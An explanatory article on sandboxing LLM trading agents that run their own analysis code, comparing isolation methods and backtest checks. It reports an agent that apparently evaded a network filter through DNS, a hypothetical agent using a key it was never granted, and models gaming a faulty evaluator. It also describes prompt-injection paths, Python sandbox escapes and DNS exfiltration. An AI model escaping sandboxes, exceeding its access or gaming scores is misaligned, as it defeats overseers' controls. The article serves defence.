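# Sandboxes and compute limits for trading agents that run their own analysis code

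## Why a trading agent runs its own code, and what can go wrong

A trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to research markets and to propose or place trades. In many trading agents, the model also writes scripts, usually in Python, that compute a statistic or test a strategy on past prices, and the software around the model runs them. These scripts are called generated code when they run without a person reading every line first.

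The standard precaution is to run generated code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and resources the code can use. Trading work needs three limits in particular: a fixed set of software libraries, limited access to market data, and a compute budget, which caps the processor time, memory, GPU time or money a task may use.

Trading agents have spread well beyond professional firms. At the end of September 2026, the US broker Robinhood began offering agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, which lets people connect their own agent. The platforms listed in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* include Claude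 Code and Codex, which write and run code, often on the customer's own computer. The computer that runs this code may also hold family photographs, saved passwords and a live connection to a brokerage account.

### One research cycle

A piece of research starts with data, say ten years of daily prices. The model writes a script, and the surrounding software (the harness) passes it to a Python interpreter, captures the printed output and adds it to the model's next input. The model then corrects the script or moves on. If the trading idea still looks good, the next script is a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past data. It steps through the days in order, applies the trading rule to the prices known by each day, subtracts trading costs and adds up the profit. Finally, the agent proposes an order that specifies which stock to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how much.

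*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that contains most of this cycle. Its agents traded simulated money at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026, choosing among 6 cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks in a new round of decisions every four hours. One configuration divides each round among several agents. A manager sends questions to specialists, including the CoderAgent, which handles calculations. The CoderAgent can run Python scripts and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and can read and write files, but it has no trading tool. It is instructed to do "targeted calculations or quick validations" and to use explicit print statements, so that the result appears in the output the model reads. It then reports what it computed, the method, the limitations, and how the result should affect the trade. The manager combines the specialists' reports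 into a plan, and a separate ExecutionAgent, which has only trading tools, places the orders.

Other LiveMACE configurations give one agent both the Python tool and the trading tool. In the first round of one such run, GPT-5.4 fetched prices for all 23 assets, downloaded their histories and used Python to rank them on momentum, volatility and three other measures. After checking the leading candidates against recent news, it bought 13 Nvidia shares for $2,452.39 in simulated money. LiveMACE largely leaves out backtests, since the CoderAgent's job is to run quick checks rather than simulations over years of prices.

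### Why code is more reliable than arithmetic in text

A language model writes numbers as it writes words, by predicting what is likely to come next, and the numbers are usually but not always right. On 5 May, a GPT-5.4 agent in the LiveMACE benchmark was trading under a rule that no single asset could exceed 15% of the account. It wrote that its holding of the cryptocurrency SOL was about 13.66% and that buying another $600 would keep it under the cap. The account was worth a little over $10,000, so the purchase added nearly six percentage points, and the benchmark's rule checker calculated the holding after the trade at 19.44%. The agent had a Python tool, and a one-line script would have given the correct sum if it included the existing holding.

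Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, asked models for 14 financial indicators from the annual reports of 19 Chinese companies. When a calculation needed figures from more than one financial statement, GPT-oss-120B scored 42.1% when it reasoned in text and 59.8% when it wrote code for a Python sandbox. On plain look-ups, writing code did not improve GPT-oss-120B's score, and the score of the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 92.6% to 68.4%. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), one model worked out the method and a second turned it into a program, which corrected 91.7% of the numerical errors. Both studies used models weaker than today's, so the gain from writing code may well be smaller now.

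Code has advantages besides accurate arithmetic. A script with fixed inputs and settings can be run again and checked, which is one reason *CIFQA* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, leaves all arithmetic to Python engines and uses the language model only for interpreting, planning and wording. Code can also handle questions that existing tools don't cover. In *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, Blondel, Busser and Loisel describe an analyst agent at the planning-software company Pigment that had tools for a few calculations. Letting the model write code meant the company did not have to build another tool for every new kind of question.

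And then there is volume.

### The running example: every pair among 500 stocks

In pairs trading, an old strategy, a trader picks two stocks whose prices usually move together and waits for an unusual gap between them. The trader then buys the stock that looks cheap and bets against the one that looks expensive. The trade makes money if the gap closes. Suppose a user asks an agent to test this strategy on every pair among 500 stocks, with 20 parameter settings per pair (how many days of history to use, how wide a gap to wait for). Suppose also that each test takes 0.05 seconds on one processor core.

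- Pairs: 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750
- Tests: 124,750 × 20 = 2,495,000
- Time: 2,495,000 × 0.05 seconds = 124,750 seconds, or about 35 CPU-hours

A CPU-hour is one core working for one hour, so a machine with 32 cores could finish in a little over an hour. No model could sensibly work through 2.5 million tests in text, so this job requires code.

Changing a line or two of the script can greatly increase the time or memory it needs, and a person skimming the script could easily miss the change. With 200 settings instead of 20, the job takes about 347 CPU-hours. Testing groups of three stocks instead of two, at the original 20 settings, means testing 20,708,500 groups, which would take one core about 240 days. The script can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Keeping ten years of daily results for each of the original tests, at eight bytes a day, takes about 50 gigabytes.

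### Where the code runs

The machine that runs the agent's code is called the host. Every program on it reaches files, memory and networks through the kernel, the central part of the operating system. By default, a script gets the permissions of the user who started it, so it can open that user's documents, read saved passwords, connect to the internet and use every processor core.

A sandbox takes most of this away. One common form is a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. A flaw in the kernel can let code escape, so operators who worry about that choose stronger isolation. Traffic or data leaving the sandbox is called egress. It includes uploads to websites and the printed output that goes back to the model, which is easy to forget because the agent cannot work without it.

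For the pairs test, a compute budget might be 40 CPU-hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. The original job would finish within that budget if it kept few results in memory. The version that tests groups of three would run out of CPU time with less than 1% of its work done, and the script that keeps its daily results in memory would hit the memory limit.

### Four sources of harm

An agent's code can fail or give misleading results without any attacker, and a sandbox does not correct this. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing strategy code, found scripts that did not fit the software they had to plug into, scripts that crashed, and scripts that ran but used plausible, wrong financial logic. The last kind is the most troublesome because nothing visibly fails. For instance, a backtest may contain look-ahead, which means it uses data that was not yet available at the simulated moment,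 such as a day's closing price to decide on a purchase that morning. The resulting profits look impressive but are fictitious. Even correct code can mislead when an agent tests many strategies. If a worthless strategy has one chance in a thousand of looking good by luck, 2,495,000 tests of worthless strategies will produce about 2,500 that look good.

An agent can also go wrong without malice by repeating itself. In LiveMACE, Zhao and colleagues recorded one response from Grok-4.20 that requested essentially the same function 1,363 times. The harness capped the number of calls and removed duplicates, but the behaviour recurred, and the run got stuck in timeouts and retries. In another run, the benchmark's account data lagged behind its trades. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed an order, got back its old positions, treated this as a delay and placed the order again, several times.

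In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a news item, and the model follows it as an instruction. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested various attacks over roughly 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. Prompt injection changed the decision 14% of the time, and fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. In *TradeTrap* (2025), injected text made an agent consistently underperform an unmodified copy, but this relied on the strong assumption that the attacker could edit the agent's own prompts.

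The 14% is not reassuring for an agent that runs code. Wang and Saxena's main test agent was a single call to GPT-4o-mini that returned buy, sell or hold, so the worst an injection could do was cause a bad trade. An injection could make an agent with a Python tool read a password file, and one success is enough to do harm. A sandbox cannot detect fabricated news, because the agent is working as intended with false information. Protection against that has to come from checking sources and limiting orders.

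Malicious code can also come from libraries, the ready-made code that scripts import. Analysis scripts rely heavily on libraries, and imported code runs with the same permissions as the script that imports it. An attacker can publish a malicious library under a name close to that of a popular one. If the model requests the wrong name, the attacker's code can run before the analysis begins.

Things can also go wrong without a bug or an attacker, when a model pursues its task by means nobody intended. An agent told to finish the pairs test by morning might find a key to a larger cluster in a configuration file and use it, even though the user never gave it permission to use that cluster. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

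These causes are often impossible to tell apart while the code is running. A script that reads a key and sends it to an unknown address does the same damage whether the cause is an attacker, a library or a model that went beyond its task. Blondel and colleagues therefore treat all generated code as untrusted, whether a user steered the model towards something unsafe on purpose or by accident.

### Five things to protect

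| What to protect | What generated code could do |
|---|---|
| The host | Delete or alter files, or install software that outlasts the task |
| Credentials: passwords, and the keys with which programs log in to brokers and data vendors | Read them and send them out |
| Licensed data | Copy out prices that a vendor's contract keeps inside a platform |
| Shared compute | Take processors, memory or GPUs that other people's work needs |
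| The trading account | Place orders directly, or produce a wrong result that leads to a bad order |

Protecting a customer's money does little to protect their account data. An agent that connects to Robinhood can trade only in a dedicated account, which keeps its orders away from the customer's other money. But it can read the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has. If its code also has unrestricted outbound network access, it can send all of that data elsewhere.

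So knowing that an agent "runs in a sandbox" tells us little unless we also know what is limited, what enforces the limit, and what the agent can still reach.

Telling a model to follow a rule is a weak way to enforce it. One LiveMACE configuration put hard trading rules in the agents' prompts, and Zhao and colleagues counted the rounds in which an agent followed all of them. The best model did so in 89% of rounds and the worst in 61%. Price movements caused some of the breaches, but bad arithmetic and orders sized right up to the cap caused many others.

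The CoderAgent's lack of a trading tool is a stronger limit because the harness enforces it. Each role gets only its own tools, and nothing written in a news item can add one. The harness also stops each specialist after 20 model turns. However, the published limits cover turns and steps, not processor time or memory, and a single turn can start a 35-hour job. The CoderAgent can also affect the trading account indirectly. If it reports a wrong figure, the manager may base a plan on that figure, and the ExecutionAgent will carry out the plan.

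## SysTradeBench: a test sandbox for AI-written trading strategies

*SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tests 17 language models on turning written descriptions of 12 trading strategies into working Python code. Its sandbox limits processor time and memory, which LiveMACE's published limits don't cover, and its harness checks whether a backtest uses data from the future. The models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken both and would probably pass more of the checks.

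### What a model submits

Each strategy starts as a document in plain English, plus a file that fixes its rules and parameters. The 12 strategies include pairs trading and one that bets a price will return to its average. The latter buys when a stock closes more than two standard deviations below its 20-day average, and sells when the price returns to the average or the position has lost 10%.

The model uses this material to write a strategy card, which restates the rules in a fixed format, and a Python program. The program must produce two logs when it runs. The trade log lists every trade with its prices, profit and reasons. The audit log has one row for each bar (one day or one minute of prices), showing the signal, the position and the account value. The harness picks ten trades at random and compares the logs. The check fails if, for example, the trade log contains a purchase on 10 April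 but the audit log has no buy signal for that day.

The harness then sends the model scores and error messages, and the model may change up to 50 lines of its program but not the trading rules. To check that the rules haven't changed, the harness compares a hash of the card's rules (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) with the original hash. But the card only describes the program, so a model could change what the program does without changing the card. The harness therefore also runs the old and new versions on short, artificial price series and flags large differences for a person to review.

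### The sandbox's settings

The programs run under these limits:

- Network: no access
- Market data: one folder, read-only
- Writing: one folder, for logs
- Libraries: only those on a list, with an error for any other import
- Memory: 8 GB
- Time: 10 minutes of processor time per backtest

Read-only data keeps one submission from altering the prices that the next submission will use. The library list in the paper's main text has numpy, pandas and TA-Lib, and an appendix adds matplotlib and SciPy. A short list lowers the risk of importing a malicious package, but it means that a model has to write the statistical test for the pairs strategy itself. The test checks whether two prices stay together over the long run, and neither version of the list includes statsmodels, the library many Python users would choose for it.

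The 500-stock pairs job would not finish in a single run in this sandbox. At 0.05 seconds per test, ten minutes is enough for 12,000 tests, but the job has 2,495,000, so an agent would have to split it into 208 runs.

### Keeping the future out of a backtest

Look-ahead is often accidental. In pandas, which many trading programs use to handle tables of prices, `shift(1)` fetches yesterday's value and `shift(-1)` fetches tomorrow's, so a mistaken minus sign can make a bad strategy look very good.

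Before a program runs, the SysTradeBench harness scans its source code for suspicious patterns, such as negative shifts, positions ahead of the current bar, and words like "future" or "peek". A match only produces a warning, because some uses are legitimate. For example, once the backtest has finished, a program may look up the next day's price to measure how good its signals were.

During the run, the program gets a wrapper around the price table instead of the table itself. If the program requests a bar later than the one the simulation has reached, the wrapper raises an error and the submission fails. For strategies that trade on minute bars, the harness also checks timestamps and logs a warning if, for example, a moving average at 10:30 includes prices from 10:35.

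The wrapper is the only one of these defences that fails a submission outright, but it is hard to make work because the harness in the published protocol hands the whole data set to the strategy in one call. Much pandas code then calculates an entire column at once instead of moving through the days, so there is no obvious "current day" for the wrapper to enforce. A simpler design gives the program only the data up to the simulated day, then calls it again for the next day. This is slower, but it keeps future prices out of the sandbox.

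Another way to find look-ahead is to change later prices and check whether earlier results change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes such a test for programs that calculate a daily score for each stock. The detector generates random prices and calculates the scores, then alters every price after some day T and recalculates. The two sets of scores must match to within 0.0000000001 up to day T. The detector also cuts the data off at several dates and checks that the earlier scores stay the same.

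This can catch mistakes that a code scan would probably miss. In NumPy, a negative position counts backwards from the end of the list. If a program on day 50 looks up the price 200 days earlier, it uses position −150. If the list is long enough, NumPy returns a price from near the end of the data without an error message.

Changing the future data doesn't find every leak either. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, planted 33 leaks in test pipelines, and a detector that compared two runs missed 18 of them. Such a detector finds only the leaks that its chosen data and dates trigger. Fonseca also proves that if the values in the data can determine when other data becomes available, no checker can certify every clean backtest as free of look-ahead.

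Ordinary backtests rarely work that way, because prices and reports usually come out on a schedule. For pipelines that keep to this restriction, Fonseca built a checker that examines them without running them. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected some clean pipelines. It works only on pipelines written in a small formal language, so someone would first have to translate an agent's free-form Python.

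Fonseca also separates the time a figure describes from the time it became available. Investors may not see a company's profits for January to March until May, and the company may correct them later. A timestamp check that uses the end of March would let an agent use those profits in an April decision. SysTradeBench largely avoids this problem because it uses only prices, but an agent that reads company accounts would face it.

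*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the control in the data tools instead. Its agents get company filings through a tool with "temporal locking", which is meant to keep out filings from after the simulated date. A second tool supplies market data with look-ahead detection, and a third runs Python in a sandbox. The paper describes each tool in one line and doesn't explain how it works. *CLQT* (2026), another trading benchmark, describes its date lock more fully. Every request for data, including news and the agent's own stored notes, goes through a component named TimeGate, which returns only items dated no later than the simulated moment.

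A date lock works only if the agent has no other source of data. A script that can download prices from the internet can bypass the lock, even if nobody intended it to. SysTradeBench's network block therefore matters for valid backtests as well as for security.

No tool can stop a model from using what it learned in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of look-ahead. A model trained on text from 2025 may have learned which stocks did well that year. CLQT therefore tests each model only on dates after its training data ends. SysTradeBench is less exposed to this problem because the documents fix the rules and parameters, but an agent that chooses its own pairs from 500 stocks could favour companies that did well in its training data.

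Information about the test data can also leak through feedback. Cao and colleagues had three models revise the strategy that bets on prices returning to their average. The feedback between rounds included returns on the 2025 test data, and in the last round the models were also given a target return of at least 10%. In that round the return rose from −4.57% on one trade to 22.2% on 12 trades. This could happen without any program reading a future price, so the wrapper couldn't catch it. Because the models had been given earlier versions' test results, the 22.2% is poor evidence of how the strategy would do in another year. The trading rules were also supposed to stay fixed, so such a large jump suggests that at least one version didn't follow them. An agent that revises its own backtests needs some data whose results it doesn't see until the end.

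More goes wrong when agents also have to find their own data and build the backtest. *FINCosmos*, by a different group (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tested this in November 2026 with newer agents, including Claude Code running Opus 5.5. In 55 of 120 sessions, the delivered data stayed within the permitted dates, and in 63, every trade came after the signal that triggered it. A five-minute limit cut off 70% of the agents' turns, so some of the other sessions failed because they delivered nothing to check. A simulated user was satisfied with 35 of the sessions, but 15 of those used data from after the cutoff or traded before the signal.

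### The same trades every time

If a backtest produces different trades each time it runs, nobody can check it or tell whether a change to the code helped. The SysTradeBench harness therefore runs each submission three times, with a different random seed each time. It hashes the start time, end time, direction and profit of every trade in each run, and all three hashes must match.

Programs can fail this test for simple reasons, such as keeping values in memory from an earlier run or merging tables without sorting them afterwards. The pairs job has an extra risk if 32 cores share the work, because results come back in whatever order they finish. A program that keeps the first 100 good pairs could therefore keep different pairs each time.

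A program may use random numbers if it sets its own fixed seed at the start. This makes the result repeatable, but it can hide the fact that a profit came from luck. Suppose a program tests a random 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs. With a fixed seed it will pass, even if most other samples of 1,000 would have lost money. To find that out, someone has to vary the seed inside the program and compare the profits.

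Cao and colleagues also allow profits to differ by about one part in a million, since computers round decimals. Any difference would change the hash, so the harness would have to round the profits before hashing them. Cao and colleagues don't mention this step.

The test applies to the program, not the model that wrote it. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) attributes this to rounding, hardware and the way servers batch requests. Asking the model again may therefore produce a different program, so anyone who wants to repeat an agent's research has to save the code it wrote and the data it used.

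### What passed

Seventeen models and 12 strategies make 204 possible submissions. Cao and colleagues report that 78.4% parsed, meaning that the harness could read them, and that 61.8% passed every check. They also publish pass rates for each model, which add up to these totals:

| Check | What it requires | Passed, of 204 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The harness can read the submission | 172 |
| Format | The required fields are present | 163 |
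| Execution | The program runs without errors | 153 |
| Determinism | Three seeds give the same trades | 152 |
| Look-ahead | No use of future data | 160 |
| Audit | The logs are at least 95% complete | 144 |

The 172 submissions that parsed are 84.3% of the total. SysTradeBench reports 78.4%, which matches the look-ahead row and may be the wrong figure. The number of fully valid submissions is also uncertain, because the reported rate of 61.8% works out to 126, but the breakdown by strategy adds up to 138.

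More submissions passed the look-ahead check than ran without errors, so at least seven must have passed it without running properly. A program that crashes early may never reach the line that reads tomorrow's price, so a pass may just mean that the harness detected no look-ahead before the program stopped.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3 passed every check on all 12 strategies, while DeepSeek-R1 did so for one. Simple strategies passed more often. A strategy that compares two moving averages passed 88.2% of the time, and one that tries to beat a stock index passed 35.3%.

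Cao and colleagues then ran valid submissions on samples of the test data, and 217 of 235 runs (92.3%) finished without an error. The other 18 crashed on bugs that would take a line or two to fix, even though the programs had passed the earlier checks. But each sample was only ten bars long. The return-to-average strategy needs 20 bars to calculate its first average, so it could not have traded unless the harness also supplied earlier prices. The 92.3% completion rate is therefore evidence that the programs start and finish, but only weak evidence that they trade correctly.

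### Is ten minutes enough?

Cao and colleagues postponed the full set of backtests because of the computing it would need. Testing 17 models on 12 strategies at five levels of trading cost would require 1,020 backtests, which they estimated would take about 450 CPU-hours. That averages 26 minutes per backtest, far over the sandbox's ten-minute limit. They don't specify whether the estimate covers three runs of each backtest, one per seed. If it does, a single run averages about nine minutes, just within the limit.

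Even an average of nine minutes would be a problem, because the jobs are so different. Five of the 12 strategies use only daily prices, about 500 bars per asset, and should finish quickly. The other seven can also run on minute bars, about a million per asset over two years. If the daily strategies take almost no time, the other seven average about 15 minutes per run, and the harness would stop many of them. The ten-bar samples were too short to show this problem.

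A limit set too low makes a correct but slow program look like a broken one. It is safer to time a few full-length runs first, then set the limit with some margin. For the pairs job, an agent could similarly time 1,000 tests before requesting a budget for 2.5 million.

### A network block made of Python

Cao and colleagues block network access with import hooks, which are pieces of code that Python runs before it imports a library and that can refuse the import. These hooks refuse `socket`, `urllib` and `requests`, which Python programs commonly use to reach the internet. A scan of the source code is supposed to reject hostile programs before they run. Cao and colleagues write that the sandbox "prevents most code injection/escape attacks".

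The scan can't do this reliably. No scan can decide for every program whether it will stop, so some infinite loops will get through. The time limit would end those, but it wouldn't stop a program that copies a password in a fraction of a second.

A more basic weakness of import hooks is that they run inside the same Python process as the code they restrict. Unless something outside Python also blocks the network, the process still has network access, and the hooks remove only the usual way of using it. That is enough to stop code that isn't designed to evade the hooks, but malicious code might use another route, since Python has many features that interact.

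*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) shows how hard it is to close every way out of a sandbox. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, spent three years trying to confine untrusted code by hiding sensitive parts of Python from it. Version 1.0 came out in June 2010, and the first vulnerability turned up three months later. Stinner blocked the feature involved, but other people found more vulnerabilities. In a 2013 security challenge, participants found two new ones in less than a day, both in features that seemed unrelated to security.

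Stinner concluded that the project was "broken by design". The security of pysandbox depended on the core of Python, which included more than 126,000 lines of C code, and a single bug anywhere could let code escape. The restrictions had also made ordinary programming difficult. For example, code could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary. The next day Stinner confirmed the decision to give up on sandboxing Python.

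Stinner also had to remove the project's time limit because it didn't work while Python was running heavy calculations in C. NumPy and pandas do much of their work in compiled code like this, so a time limit for trading research should be enforced from outside the Python process.

Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, replied in the same discussion that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were those built on the underlying platform's mechanisms, such as Linux containers. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, has a sandbox based on this principle. It runs the untrusted code in one process, and a separate process controls which of that code's requests are carried out.

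Python's official documentation now has a similar warning about audit hooks, a related feature that reports what a program is doing and can stop it. According to *gh-87604* (2022), the change that added the warning, malicious code "can trivially disable or bypass" hooks added this way.

More recent software for AI agents has had the same problem. For example, smolagents, a library for building agents from the AI company Hugging Face, ran generated code in a restricted interpreter with checks before and during the run. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could still escape the interpreter in version 1.14.0 and run any code on the host by using libraries and functions that the interpreter allowed.

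ScrapeGraphAI is a library that has a language model write Python code to extract data from web pages, then runs that code. Bao (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI scrapegraph-ai 1.74.0 Remote Code Execution (RCE)*, reported that its "sandbox" left all of Python's built-in functions available and so isolated nothing. A prompt injection in a web page could therefore run code on the user's computer. Bao considered the flaw critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5532* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it medium and notes that the vendor did not respond. The case is weaker evidence about filters than smolagents because ScrapeGraphAI had no working filter to defeat, but a trading agent that reads news pages and writes code has the same path from web page to running code.

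Import hooks are probably enough for SysTradeBench to compare cooperative submissions fairly, because nobody is attacking it. Its models write a strategy from a fixed document and don't read web pages. The data consists of public prices from sources such as Yahoo Finance, so there is little to steal. A model that tries to download fresh prices gets an error, so every model works with the same data.

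The reply gets weaker when a model learns from its score. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, a model in training worked on a geometry problem where it had to place points inside a triangle. It placed some of them outside, and the evaluator wrongly gave the solution a score of 0.02708 instead of zero. A reward and a faulty evaluator were enough to produce this without an attacker. A model rewarded for backtest profits has a similar reason to find a way to read future prices.

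The reply doesn't apply to a live trading agent, because outsiders can attack it through prompt injection. The agent can still use import hooks, because they give non-malicious code a clear error message. But the operating system or a virtual machine has to enforce the network block, so that it holds even if code gets past every check inside Python.

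## Pigment's analyst agent: choosing how strongly to isolate the code

Pigment, the planning-software company, also began by scanning generated code for dangerous patterns and concluded that scanning can't contain hostile code. In June 2026, Blondel and colleagues described what they built instead. Pigment's Analyst agent answers questions about business plans by running pandas scripts on customers' private figures. It doesn't trade, but its work is similar to what a trading agent does with prices and positions.

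### From prototype to production

The engineers worried that scripts might read or send out sensitive data, call Pigment's internal services, attack other internal machines from inside the sandbox, or use up the available computing power.

For the prototype, Blondel and colleagues ran scripts in containers on a test platform that had no production data. They allowed only numpy and pandas, and searched each script for forbidden patterns such as import statements. The model kept adding imports however they worded the prompt. A script could also get past the search because pandas loads `os`, the Python module for handling files and running commands, and the script can reach `os` through pandas without importing it. They kept the search as a quick first filter and put the real boundary outside Python.

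In production, each script runs in its own pod, the unit in which Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines) starts and stops containers. The pods run on dedicated machines. Each pod has no network access or credentials, and its processor and memory use are capped. The script can write only to temporary folders in memory, which disappear with the pod when the script ends. gVisor, a Google software layer described below, sits between the script and the host's kernel.

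The engineers had a few weeks to build this, so they dealt with the straightforward risks first and left the most complex exploits until last. That order also makes sense for a trading agent, because any script can read a password file left in the sandbox, while attacking the kernel takes skill.

Blondel and colleagues also considered virtualisation and outside hosting, including the sandboxes that model providers offer, but decided that none gave them enough control. They also wanted to avoid the price, security and compliance checks that a new supplier would require. They published no measurements of the rejected options, so we can learn little from Pigment's choice about whether gVisor is better than a virtual machine.

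Starting a pod from nothing was slow because adding a machine to the cluster took more than 30 seconds, and downloading the container's files to it took another 8 to 12. Pigment therefore keeps dummy pods running to hold space. When a script arrives, Kubernetes removes a dummy within milliseconds, and the sandbox is ready in one to two seconds on average. Pigment pays for the dummies all the time, but users hardly notice the delay because a full answer from the Analyst takes about 25 seconds.

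### Restricting an ordinary process

Suppose a script opens `prices.csv` and then connects to a data vendor. Each step needs a system call, a request to the kernel. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which software handles that request, and therefore in which software must be free of serious flaws.

The lightest option runs the script as an ordinary process with fewer permissions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox of this kind for Linux that needs no administrator rights. Before the script starts, Sandlock uses a Linux feature called Landlock to give the kernel a list of folders that the script may read or write. When the script tries to open `prices.csv`, the kernel checks the path against the list and either opens the file or returns an error.

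When the script tries to connect to a named host, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy against an allowlist and uses that copy to make the connection itself, so the script can't change the address after the check.

On a laptop-class machine, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, of which Sandlock added 5. Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long. Checking network messages raised the time for a local round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to a request over the internet. Sandlock passed all ten of its authors' tests, but they were simple ones, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders.

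The script still uses the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng don't expect Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

### Containers

A container hides parts of the host from a script and restricts what the script can do. When the script opens `prices.csv`, the kernel looks for it in the container's own tree of files. A password file elsewhere on the host isn't in that tree unless someone put it there. When the script connects to the vendor, the kernel sends the traffic through the container's network interface, where the operator can block it.

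The host's kernel does all of this, though, and according to *Aquifer* (2026), a single kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on a shared server. Docker blocks 44 of the more than 300 Linux system calls by default, which reduces the risk.

Some products remove that protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five sandbox products with their default settings. Daytona, the only one that used ordinary containers, ran them in a privileged mode that turned off Docker's system-call filter. Code inside them could also read the host's processor model, memory size and disk serial numbers. Container products differ in these protections, so anyone choosing one needs to check its settings.

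Containers use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each one used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of a large server's memory.

### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This program is called the Sentry. When the script opens `prices.csv`, the Sentry intercepts the system call and handles it with its own code. If it needs a file from the host, it asks a helper process called the Gofer, as *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes. The Sentry also has its own networking code, according to Docker, so it handles the connection to the vendor in the same way and asks the host only for what it can't do itself.

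An attacker trying to exploit the host's kernel therefore usually has to break the Sentry first, and even the Sentry can make only a limited set of system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the different system calls that reached the host while a small pandas script ran. There were 62 from the container, 41 from gVisor and 13 from Firecracker, which runs microVMs. Fewer calls give an attacker less kernel code to probe, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws that code contains.

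*Nanvix* (2026) reports start-up and round-trip times for a small web server on one machine. With gVisor, the server took a median of 161 milliseconds to answer its first request, though one start in a hundred took more than a second. Once the server was running, a round trip took 387 microseconds, compared with 121 for a plain process and 240 in a Firecracker microVM.

The extra work on each system call matters less for calculations. *SysComb* (2026) measured a very simple system call at 166 nanoseconds, and at up to 12,019 when a separate monitoring program handled it. gVisor doesn't necessarily intercept calls in the same way, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the pairs script made one system call for each of its 2,495,000 tests, even 12,019 nanoseconds per call would add about 30 seconds to a job of 35 CPU-hours.

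### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. When the script opens `prices.csv`, the kernel inside the microVM finds the file on a virtual disk. Firecracker, which runs on the host, handles the disk request by reading from an ordinary file that holds the disk's contents. When the script connects to the vendor, the inner kernel sends data to a virtual network card, and Firecracker passes it to the host's network. The operator can remove this route by leaving out the card.

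Even if the script took complete control of the inner kernel, it would still be inside the sandbox. To reach the host, it would also have to exploit a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms, including Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, give each agent its own microVM because one server runs agents from many customers.

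A strong boundary still needs maintenance. E2B also offers its software for customers to run themselves, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B had not updated this version's default copy of Firecracker for 399 days.

Booting a Firecracker microVM took 1,055 milliseconds in the *Nanvix* tests, while restoring it from a snapshot, a saved copy of an already started machine, took 69 milliseconds. Memory can be a bigger problem, because each microVM holds memory for its own kernel, even while the agent waits for the model to reply. *TenonAgent* (2026) ran agents in Firecracker on hosts with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. With a simple setup, the hosts ran out of memory, so only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded.

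The table orders the four options by strength of isolation. The Sandlock and Docker times come from Wang and Zheng, who timed a trivial command on a laptop-class machine. The other two times come from *Nanvix*, which timed a web server on a larger machine, so the table doesn't show whether gVisor starts faster than Docker.

| Sandbox | What handles file and network requests | What must hold | Start-up |
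|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's kernel, plus a supervisor for some connections | The host's kernel and the supervisor | About 6 ms |
| Docker container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the container's settings | About 260 ms |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with limited help from the host | The Sentry, the Gofer and the host calls they use | 161 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | The microVM's own kernel | Firecracker and KVM | 1,055 ms from boot, 69 ms from a snapshot |

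### Closing the network, including name lookups

Strong kernel isolation doesn't by itself restrict network access. Deno, for example, runs generated code in microVMs but allows all outbound connections unless the customer sets an allowlist. Network restrictions have to be enforced outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside the microVM can turn off a firewall there, as Nagashima (2026) points out in *Coding Agents in KVM*.

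It also has to cover name lookups. Before a program can connect to a host such as `api.example.com`, the Domain Name System (DNS) has to translate the name into a numerical address. If an attacker owns `evil.example` and a script has read a password, `abc123`, the script can look up `abc123.evil.example`. The local DNS server has no record of that name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's server. The attacker then has the password, even if the firewall blocks every connection from the script to that server. The attacker can also send data back to the script in the DNS replies.

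This has already happened without an attacker. According to *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by sending traffic through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover.

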